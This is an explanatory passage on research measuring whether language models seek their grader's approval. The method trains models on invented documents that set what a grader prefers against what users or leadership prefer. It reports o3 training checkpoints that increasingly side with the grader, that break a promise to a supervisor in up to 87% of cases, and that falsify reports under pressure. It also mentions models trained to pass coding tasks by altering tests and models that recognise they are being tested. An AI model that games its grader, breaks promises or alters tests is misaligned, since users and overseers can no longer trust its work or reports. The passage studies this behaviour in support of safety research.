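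A low rate of cheating is no better evidence of which mapping an agent assumes. An agent that cares only about its grader's approval will behave well whenever it expects the grader to notice and punish cheating. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that neither reward-seeking nor cheating implies the other. A model may cheat from a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without considering how anyone will score it.

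### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A direct test has to change what a model believes its grader rewards while keeping the task the same. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, carried out at Apollo Research and OpenAI. Simply describing the grader in the prompt proved unreliable. One model, asked for an odd number and told that a grader rewarded even ones, answered 4. Other models recognised similar set-ups as tests and sided with the user, in at least one case because the model expected graders to reward that.

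The researchers therefore continued training the models on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers. They made two copies of each model. The documents for one copy stated that the grader preferred a certain style of code and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The documents for the other copy reversed the two preferences. If f is the style, the measure is

gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other party doesn't) − (rate of f when the other party prefers f and the grader doesn't)

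The opposition between what the grader likes and what users like is essential, because a model that learns only that the grader likes a style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. The gap changed little when the documents described a conflict between users and leadership, or between either of them and a fictional European law.

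They also tested honesty by making a model promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often two versions broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. An observer who saw only the 9% figure might have thought the later version was more honest than the earlier one. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

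The measure also worked on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to pass by altering the tests. In one, the average gap in the grader's favour on a simple style choice rose from 33 points in the unmodified model to 86. In the other, it rose only from 2 to 15, which matched Redwood's impression that the training had affected this model less deeply.

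This is much better evidence of what a model pursues than a cheating rate is, but it comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The documents may also change more than beliefs. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that documents that merely discuss a model's tendency to cheat can increase or decrease its cheating. Højmark and colleagues tried to avoid this by describing only what each party wanted, never how models behaved. They also warn that more capable models might notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

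The gap also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid being modified and so protect some other goal. The experiment compares a grader's wishes with those of other people, so it covers only part of the chain from the world to the stored reward. It doesn't test whether the late version of o3 would want the grader's actual approval or be satisfied with a forged record of it.
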